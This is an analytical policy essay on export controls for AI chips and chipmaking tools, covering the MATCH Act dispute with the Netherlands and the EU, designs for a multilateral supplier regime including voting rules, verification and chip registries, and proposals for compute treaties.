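The U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have American officials ask allied supplier countries to adopt two kinds of stricter controls on equipment. One would cover sales of certain hard-to-replace tools to anywhere in China or other countries of concern. The other would cover a much wider range of goods sold to or serviced at designated factories, with licence applications refused as a matter of policy.

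If any allied supplier had not adopted equivalent controls within 150 days of enactment, American officials would have to apply US controls to its exports. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking verifiable steps. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the deadline would be 31 May, or 29 August with the full extension. The United States could lift its controls once an ally had adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally backed down. The act would expire after five years.

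The wider range of goods would cover nearly every modern machine, because it would include foreign products with any controlled American content and products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. The designated factories would include all those run by Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese chipmakers, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The servicing ban could matter as much as the sales ban, because China already owns many lithography machines, which need regular maintenance and spare parts.

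The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that uneven controls leave gaps and disadvantage American toolmakers, and the House committee's findings support both claims. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States used to adopt stricter controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but Congress now considers that period over.

The Dutch government has campaigned against the bill for months. In November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that controls between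 allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Germany also has a commercial interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply key parts of ASML's machines. The governments probably object sincerely to American authority over their exports, but their objection also protects their companies' income.

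The MATCH Act's chances were uncertain in early December 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that support in Congress for tighter chip controls had grown after the Nvidia smuggling allegations, possibly enough to override a presidential veto. The act's sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. But on 8 December IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

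The United States may also struggle to carry out its threat. If ASML disobeyed, Washington could fine it or cut it off from American technology. But TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's processors, and Intel needs them for its American factories. Punishing ASML severely would therefore damage the industry that the controls are meant to protect. ASML would probably still comply, because it could not build its best machines without its American operations. But the Dutch government has more bargaining power than it might seem to have.

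### Could the allies manage without Washington?

People who think chip controls need a dominant power can point to US enforcement. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment it had re-exported from South Korea without licences, according to Miller & Chevalier. The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year and has asked for another $215 million. No other supplier state is known to have imposed penalties on this scale over chip equipment, and none has a rule that covers foreign-made goods so broadly.

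The order of events also supports this view. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 came nine to eleven months after the American controls of October 2022, and followed sustained pressure. Both governments already had the same information about China's chip industry before the American controls, but had not acted on their own. Each had reason to fear that its firms would lose sales to the other's firms or to American competitors. The United States reduced that fear by moving first and making its own companies bear the initial cost.

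US allies have expanded their own controls since 2022. The EU now has a common list of controlled advanced chipmaking equipment, Japan and Britain have similar controls, and the Dutch government has tightened its own several times. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that need government approval. These controls remain in force whatever Washington does, unless the governments that imposed them repeal them. The EU added some advanced computing chips to its list in September 2026, eight months after the United States began to consider selling such chips to China.

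People who stress this development see American reversals as the larger danger. An ally that adopts a control at Washington's request gives up sales and risks Chinese retaliation. If the United States then bargains away its own controls, the ally has taken those losses for no benefit. Since 2025 Washington has withdrawn a worldwide chip rule, opened the way for H200 sales and suspended the Affiliates Rule. This makes it hard for the same government to argue that ASML must stop repairing old machines in China while Nvidia may apply to sell processors there. Allies made the same complaint about Reagan's grain sales in 1982. The comparison is a little unfair, since the members of Congress behind the MATCH Act mostly want to restrict the processors as well.

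American companies design most AI chips, so American policy largely decides whether China can buy them legally. If Washington licenses an H200 for export to China, no Dutch or Japanese law can stop the sale. Taiwan could in theory, because TSMC makes the processor, but defying its main military backer over such a sale would be reckless. Coordination among other supplier countries therefore cannot make up for a loosening of American controls on chips.

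Chipmaking equipment is different because the Netherlands and Japan control machines that China cannot yet replace. They could keep EUV and advanced DUV machines out of China even if the United States relaxed its own controls. But they might not want to, because if Applied Materials and Lam Research returned to the Chinese market, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would put heavy pressure on their governments to let them follow. Neither government has had to make that choice, because the United States has not relaxed its main equipment controls since 2022.

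## Designing a supplier regime for AI hardware

Supplier states that wanted to govern AI hardware jointly would need rules of their own. They would have to choose a purpose, members and a decision rule, then decide what to report, how to check compliance, and how a member could leave or be removed.

### Purpose

Governments that agree on a control may want different things from it. CISSM's *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), a report from the University of Maryland, describes four approaches. A country can try to preserve its technological monopoly. Allies can use technology to build their strength relative to adversaries. Suppliers of a dangerous technology can decide together what is safe to sell and which countries or buyers should not have it. Governments can also cooperate to reduce demand for the technology.

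Wolf and Weinstein want a regime that would counter China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, make allied supply chains more resilient, keep commercial technology away from human rights abusers, and respond to Chinese and Russian policies that use civilian industry for military ends. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is concerned with safety and wants to stop developers from training the most powerful models in countries where nobody checks them.

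Drawing on earlier negotiations, James Lewis thinks in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* that partners must start from a problem they share. He would base the case for a regime on China's trade practices, appropriation of intellectual property and coercion of other states. Preserving American technological dominance, he writes, is not a shared problem and conflicts with European interests.

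A narrow purpose gives members fewer reasons to object. A government may be willing to keep chipmaking tools from an army but not to protect another member's market share. Wolf and Weinstein say the regime they propose should not serve protectionism, but they concede that security controls will be hard to tell from protectionist ones.

### Members

Several former American officials favour a much smaller group than Wassenaar. Liza Tobin, formerly of the National Security Council, would work with "a smaller set of countries" on one technology at a time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022). William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, proposes "mini-regimes" in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*. Each would cover one sector and include only the few countries that make the controlled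 items. Lewis prefers the Missile Technology Control Regime as a precedent, because it began with a handful of members that made the technology and shared political principles.

A six-member group for AI chips could consist of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan. Taiwan's status would be an obstacle, but the founders could open membership to customs territories as well as states, which is how Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002. China would object, and the other five members would have to decide whether including Taiwan was worth the retaliation.

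Six suppliers could agree on a list, but they could not stop re-exports through Singapore or Malaysia. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* therefore recommends a coalition broader than Wassenaar and mentions Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. Japan's economy ministry proposed in April 2024 to cooperate on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, according to CSIS. The suppliers could set the list themselves and invite the trading hubs to enforce it in return for easier access to chips. The hubs would be following rules they had no vote on, as they already do when they copy the Wassenaar lists.

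### What each veto protects

When a regime decides by consensus, one member's objection leaves the default outcome in place. The effect of a veto therefore depends on the default for the decision in question.

| Decision that needs consensus | Result if one member objects | Regimes with this veto |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an item to the list | The item stays off the shared list | COCOM, Wassenaar |
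| Removing an item or relaxing its threshold | The control stays | COCOM, Wassenaar |
| Permitting one sale of a listed item | The sale should not go ahead | COCOM |

A veto over additions to the control list favours members that want to sell, while vetoes over removals and individual sales favour those that want strict controls. The founders could use a different rule for each decision. If they were mainly worried about missing a dangerous technology, they could let a majority add items and require consensus to remove them. The list would then tend to grow, which European governments disliked about COCOM. The National Academies panel of 1987 preferred the opposite, requiring unanimity only for additions.

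Few governments would again let other governments veto individual exports. Lewis says that countries will not cede COCOM-style veto powers to the United States. Members might accept a much narrower veto, limited to very large orders such as the processors for a 100,000-chip data centre. Even then, a member with a competing chip industry could use its veto to block or delay a rival's sale.

### Changing the default

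A sunset clause ends a control on a fixed date unless members renew it. Suppose six governments agree in January 2027 to control a chipmaking tool for three years. By January 2030, five want to keep the control and one wants to sell the tool. If renewal requires consensus, the five need the sixth government's consent to keep the control, whereas without a sunset clause the sixth would need their consent to remove it.

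A sunset clause can make a control easier to adopt, because a hesitant government knows it can get out later. It also forces members to revisit thresholds that the market has overtaken. But it gives each member a regular chance to demand something for its vote, and a Chinese chipmaker might delay an order until the expiry date. In a regime that included Russia, a sunset clause on the whole list would let Russia end every shared control within a few years by blocking renewal. Renewal by majority avoids this and still makes members review the list.

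Founders can also let new controls take effect unless enough members object. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on the safety of ships, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A chip regime could let its technical experts revise thresholds in the same way, so that governments could block a change only by organising an objection.

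*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, applies this idea to inspections. When one member requests a short-notice inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state therefore needs 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas under a consensus rule it would need only its own.

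### How likely is agreement?

The arithmetic of consensus strongly favours small groups. As an illustration, and not an estimate for any real regime, suppose each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each member:

42 members: 0.95^42 ≈ 0.12

6 members: 0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

For 42 members to agree as often as six do, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.993. The table also shows two looser rules, and what happens if one member is certain to object while the rest still accept with probability 0.95.

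| Votes needed | 42 members | 6 members | 42 members, one certain objector | 6 members, one certain objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| All but one | 37% | 97% | 12% | 77% |
| Two-thirds | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A smaller group thus faces fewer scattered objections, but a determined member can still block its decisions. Only a different voting rule or different members can prevent this.

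A sunset clause makes a control fragile. Under the same assumption, a control that six members must renew by consensus has about a 40% chance of surviving three renewals in a row. If five of the six votes are enough, the chance is about 90%.

Governments' decisions depend on one another. Allies consult, EU members coordinate their positions, and diplomats rewrite a draft until the likely objectors can accept it. If the 42 members formed five groups that always voted alike, the chance of consensus would be 0.95^5, or 77%. Wolf and Weinstein report that the first Trump administration got the existing regimes to agree to control 37 emerging technologies, which would have been close to impossible if each proposal had only a 12% chance. However, these percentages don't show whether bargaining has left a proposal too weak to matter. Dependence can also make consensus less likely, since one member's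 open objection lets others avoid revealing their own doubts.

### When a supplier loses the vote

Majority voting would remove the veto, but a regime of sovereign states cannot force its members to comply with the result. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model voting under this constraint, so a voting system lasts only if countries find it in their interest to comply. In their model, unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions.

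This result applies especially strongly to the supply chain for AI chips. Suppose the group of six votes five to one to stop repairs to ASML's machines in China, with the Netherlands voting against. ASML does the repairs, so the other five can't carry out the decision themselves. They can only threaten the Dutch government or offer it compensation. If the threat works, it would probably have worked without a vote.

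The problem is different when several members make the same tool. If Japan were outvoted on a control and ignored it, Japanese toolmakers would gain the customers that their American and Dutch competitors had to refuse. Those competitors would then press their own governments to drop the control too.

Suppliers of irreplaceable inputs therefore keep a practical veto whatever the written rule is. According to CNAS (2023), the United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to commit to similar controls before it could effectively restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. The veto has limits, because ASML depends on American parts. But only a government with that kind of leverage over the supplier can override the veto, so a majority vote of the other members would not be enough.

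Majority voting can remove the vetoes of states that supply nothing relevant. A regime could require the consent of every member that makes the item, plus two-thirds of the rest. If three of 42 members make it, and each member again accepts with probability 0.95, the chance of adoption is about 86%, even if one of the other 39 is certain to object. Under this rule, Russia could no longer block a control on lithography machines, but the Netherlands still could.

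International bodies already give extra weight to states with the relevant industry. According to Wasil and colleagues, states with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, and the OPCW reserves some council seats for the states with the largest chemical industries in each region. They suggest that a broad AI agreement could similarly give permanent seats or extra votes to the leading AI powers. For export controls, the difficult part would be deciding which states count as suppliers. The founders would have to choose a test, such as a minimum share of world production, before they knew which proposals it would affect. Under such a test, China would have a veto over controls on gallium if it were a member.

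### Reporting

Wassenaar members tell one another about export refusals after they have made them. CSIS recommends that members of a new coalition also give advance notice of exports. South Korea, for example, might notify the other members ten working days before it licensed a large shipment of memory chips. They could share what they knew about the buyer, and South Korea would still make the decision. Exporters would lose some time, but far less than they did under COCOM.

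Belfield proposes giving each advanced AI chip a unique identifier and having companies report every transfer to a registry, from the factory to the data centre and eventually to destruction. He thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover much of the legal trade, but the smuggling cases prosecuted so far mostly involve server makers and intermediaries, so the six companies would not see many of the transfers involved in smuggling. The next phase of the proposal addresses this with a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip.

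Inspectors would not need to see every chip. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at one site and has secretly sold 100 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that the company cannot borrow chips for the visit or forge their identifiers.

### Verification

A regime can check what suppliers license, what buyers do with the chips, or neither. Wasil and colleagues compare five agreements on dangerous technologies and conclude that verification is essential.

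| Agreement | How members check compliance | A serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections of nuclear sites | Iran's secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties on nuclear arms | American and Russian inspections of each other, satellites | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended New START in 2023 |
| OPCW | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013 |
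| Wassenaar Arrangement | No inspections | Russia blocks additions to the lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | A Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff, which defectors exposed from 1989 |

The Soviet programme ran from 1973 to 1991, and the convention's voluntary reporting never revealed it. That supports the case for inspections, but the Iranian example weakens it, because Iran was already subject to inspections when an opposition group revealed its programme. A former employee also exposed the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale. A chip regime should therefore make it safe and worthwhile for insiders to report violations. This would cost much less than an inspectorate and require no new hardware.

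Inspections could also expose commercial secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected a proposed protocol in 2001. Belfield would limit data centre inspections to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring features, so that inspectors learn as little as possible about a company's models. He expects even this to take a long time. States agreed on the IAEA's model inspection agreement only thirteen years after the agency was founded.

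### Leaving and removal

Any member of an informal regime can leave, so the founders can influence only what a departing member takes with it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, after years of building up its nuclear programme as a party.

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes outdated and a company needs a steady supply to stay competitive. A state that left the regime would therefore fall behind within a few years. This prospect deters a country that depends on imports, but it is a weaker deterrent for one that already has enough chips for its purpose, since those chips keep working and nobody can take back a trained model.

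The founding text has to include a rule for removing members, as Wassenaar's experience with Russia shows. The simplest rule is consensus minus the accused member, but it fails if even one other member sides with the accused. Reinsch expects several Wassenaar members would oppose expelling Russia, turning "minus one" into "minus three or four". A two-thirds vote would keep a few such members from blocking a removal.

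Expelling a state that makes an irreplaceable product would mostly harm the other members, because it would free that state from its commitments. Suspension is usually the better penalty, because the other members could take away the offender's vote and stop sending it confidential reports while its promise to control the listed items remained in force.

### A successor regime of technology suppliers

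Wolf and Weinstein made the most detailed proposal for a successor regime in May 2022, when cooperation against Russia was at its height. Their "techno-democracies" would begin by writing down the controls they had just imposed on Russia, then agree on a charter. As a first test, they would align their rules on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes.

Members would need laws letting them control items outside the existing regimes and target particular countries. Most American allies lacked such laws at the time. Members would also have to hire more technical experts and coordinate licensing and enforcement. In return, they would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another, and the United States would exempt them from most of its rules on foreign-made goods.

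Other proposals would give the regime a broader role. In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Benson and Mouradian call for an "Economic and Technology Security Regime" that would also screen investments and coordinate industrial strategy. In *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich propose a body with three tasks: rules of governance, help for countries that lack the capacity to enforce controls, and the controls themselves. These additions give members more to gain but also more to disagree about. Wolf and Weinstein warn that trying to pursue all of their own new objectives at once would probably fail.

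The main objection to a new regime is China's economic weight, which leads China-US Focus to question whether a COCOM-style framework is feasible. Weinstein herself told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022) that the success against Russia was unique and that a similar approach to China "would yield vastly different results", partly because so many supply chains run through China. Reinsch, in *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, adds that China is more able and more willing to retaliate. He still supports a new regime but predicts "a long slog". According to CSIS, European governments are wary of joining anything that explicitly targets China.

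More than four years later, no such regime exists, although the plurilateral controls and the American licence exception put parts of the proposal into practice. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* instead proposes improving the existing regimes with better risk assessment, regular reviews and more contact with outsiders. That would take less effort and be less provocative, but it would leave every member's veto in place.

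### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use chip exports to reward safe AI development. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts what nuclear material and equipment can be exported to states without IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards for training the largest models and monitor whether states applied them. Members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state that failed could qualify later by correcting the problem.

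The controls would be narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Supply is also more concentrated than in the nuclear trade. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

Belfield lists three downsides. The agreement would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and methods that need less computing power. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it as a new division between haves and have-nots. It could also antagonise China, though he points out that, unlike a flat ban, it would give China a way to regain access to chips.

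Some of his assumptions have become outdated since September 2024. He described diversion as relatively small, which no longer fits the estimates of chip smuggling. He expected American controls to continue with bipartisan support, but Washington has since allowed some sales that it used to refuse. The proposal also builds on national rules for the largest training runs, but as Ansari notes, the United States revoked its main one, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025.

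A more basic difficulty is that the agreement puts pressure on importers. American firms design most AI chips, and American companies buy a large share of them. If an American laboratory ignored the safety standards, only Taiwan or another foreign supplier could withhold supplies from it, and none is likely to try. Nuclear trade has a similar asymmetry, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about it for decades.

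### Compute treaties

Some researchers want a treaty that limits how much computing power (compute) anyone, including the suppliers, may use to train an AI model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called a "Compute Pause Button". It would halt training above an agreed threshold through limits built into chips, a registry of chips and their users, and legal measures such as export controls and production quotas. Separate sets of rules would define what is allowed, prevent or punish violations, and check compliance afterwards.

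They mention thresholds that other proposals have used, including 10^25 operations for a training run. A simple calculation shows what inspectors would have to find. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. A treaty that set its threshold at that cluster size would therefore need much tighter tracking than exists now.

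A safety threshold also has to fall over time, whereas Wassenaar's members repeatedly raised their computer threshold to keep up with the market. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power. If the necessary computing power halved every year, for example, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years to have the same effect. Under a consensus rule, one member could block each reduction, and the treaty would gradually stop working. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and that regulators be able to act quickly. A schedule of automatic reductions, which members could suspend only by a large majority, would protect the treaty better.

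The technology is another obstacle, because the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as secure meters on chips, are the least mature. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking in a few countries, which makes such controls practical, may not last much longer than it would take to develop and deploy them.

### Who would enforce it

All of these proposals depend to some degree on a dominant power. Wolf and Weinstein's main incentive is an exemption from American rules, which works only while the United States has such rules and enforces them. They also note that the American system has more technical, intelligence and enforcement staff per head than its allies' systems. Belfield's proposal builds on the American chip controls. A compute treaty would need both the United States and China to accept limits on their own companies.

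The country that initiates a supplier regime need not dominate it. According to CSIS, everyone knew that Wassenaar was an American initiative, but a Dutch diplomat chaired the plenary, a Norwegian chaired the group on guidelines, and a German chaired the group on lists. Lewis recommends a similar approach now, perhaps with a joint proposal from the United States, Japan and a large European economy.

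Raising money would be much easier than replacing the threat of losing American customers and technology. For example, a charge of $10 per chip on five million chips a year would raise $50 million, slightly more than the extra $44 million that American export enforcement received for 2026. Members could spend it on a shared registry and on inspectors stationed in the main trading hubs.

A few controls need less outside enforcement. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government can withhold them without worrying that a competitor will take the sale. The Netherlands bears the whole cost, and the other members could fairly compensate it, for instance through research contracts. Dutch, Japanese and American firms compete in some other chipmaking tools, and there each government has to trust the others to hold back too. Without American pressure, a small group would have to rely on shared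 licensing data and on each member knowing that if it cheated, the control would soon end for everyone.

### What other countries would get

Most countries make no AI hardware but could help enforce controls on it, so a regime needs something to offer them. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, partly to give states a reason to join. Belfield wants his proposed agency to combine controls with similar support, helping members that need skills and computing infrastructure. A French commission proposed similar measures, including a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest.

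Sharing a dual-use technology can also undermine the controls. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and suppliers founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. Remote access to a data centre is a safer benefit to offer than chips, because the operator can end it. But a government that wants its own AI industry may not be satisfied with a service that foreigners can switch off. Among suppliers, CSIS's *Building A Tech Alliance* predicts that dividing funding and intellectual property will be the hardest issue in any joint technology development.

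### Safety goals and a rival

A regime directed at China could serve a common safety goal if China could earn access to chips by accepting inspections. The suppliers would have to be willing to sell advanced chips to China if it complied, and Beijing would have to believe that they would. A government whose main aim is to stay ahead of China has little reason to make that offer. If it withholds chips no matter how safely Chinese laboratories behave, the controls give those laboratories no incentive to behave safely.

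Using the same controls as bargaining chips in trade talks creates a similar problem. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that this puts their credibility at risk. If China can obtain chips by releasing critical minerals, it does not need to offer inspections.

Each purpose could also have its own agreement. The supplier states would keep their controls on equipment, while the United States and China negotiated limits on the most dangerous training runs and checked each other's compliance. Wasil and colleagues suggest the START treaties as a model, since they let two nuclear rivals inspect each other's forces for years. The chip controls might help bring China to such talks, but they could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wanted inspections mainly to see how far behind China was.
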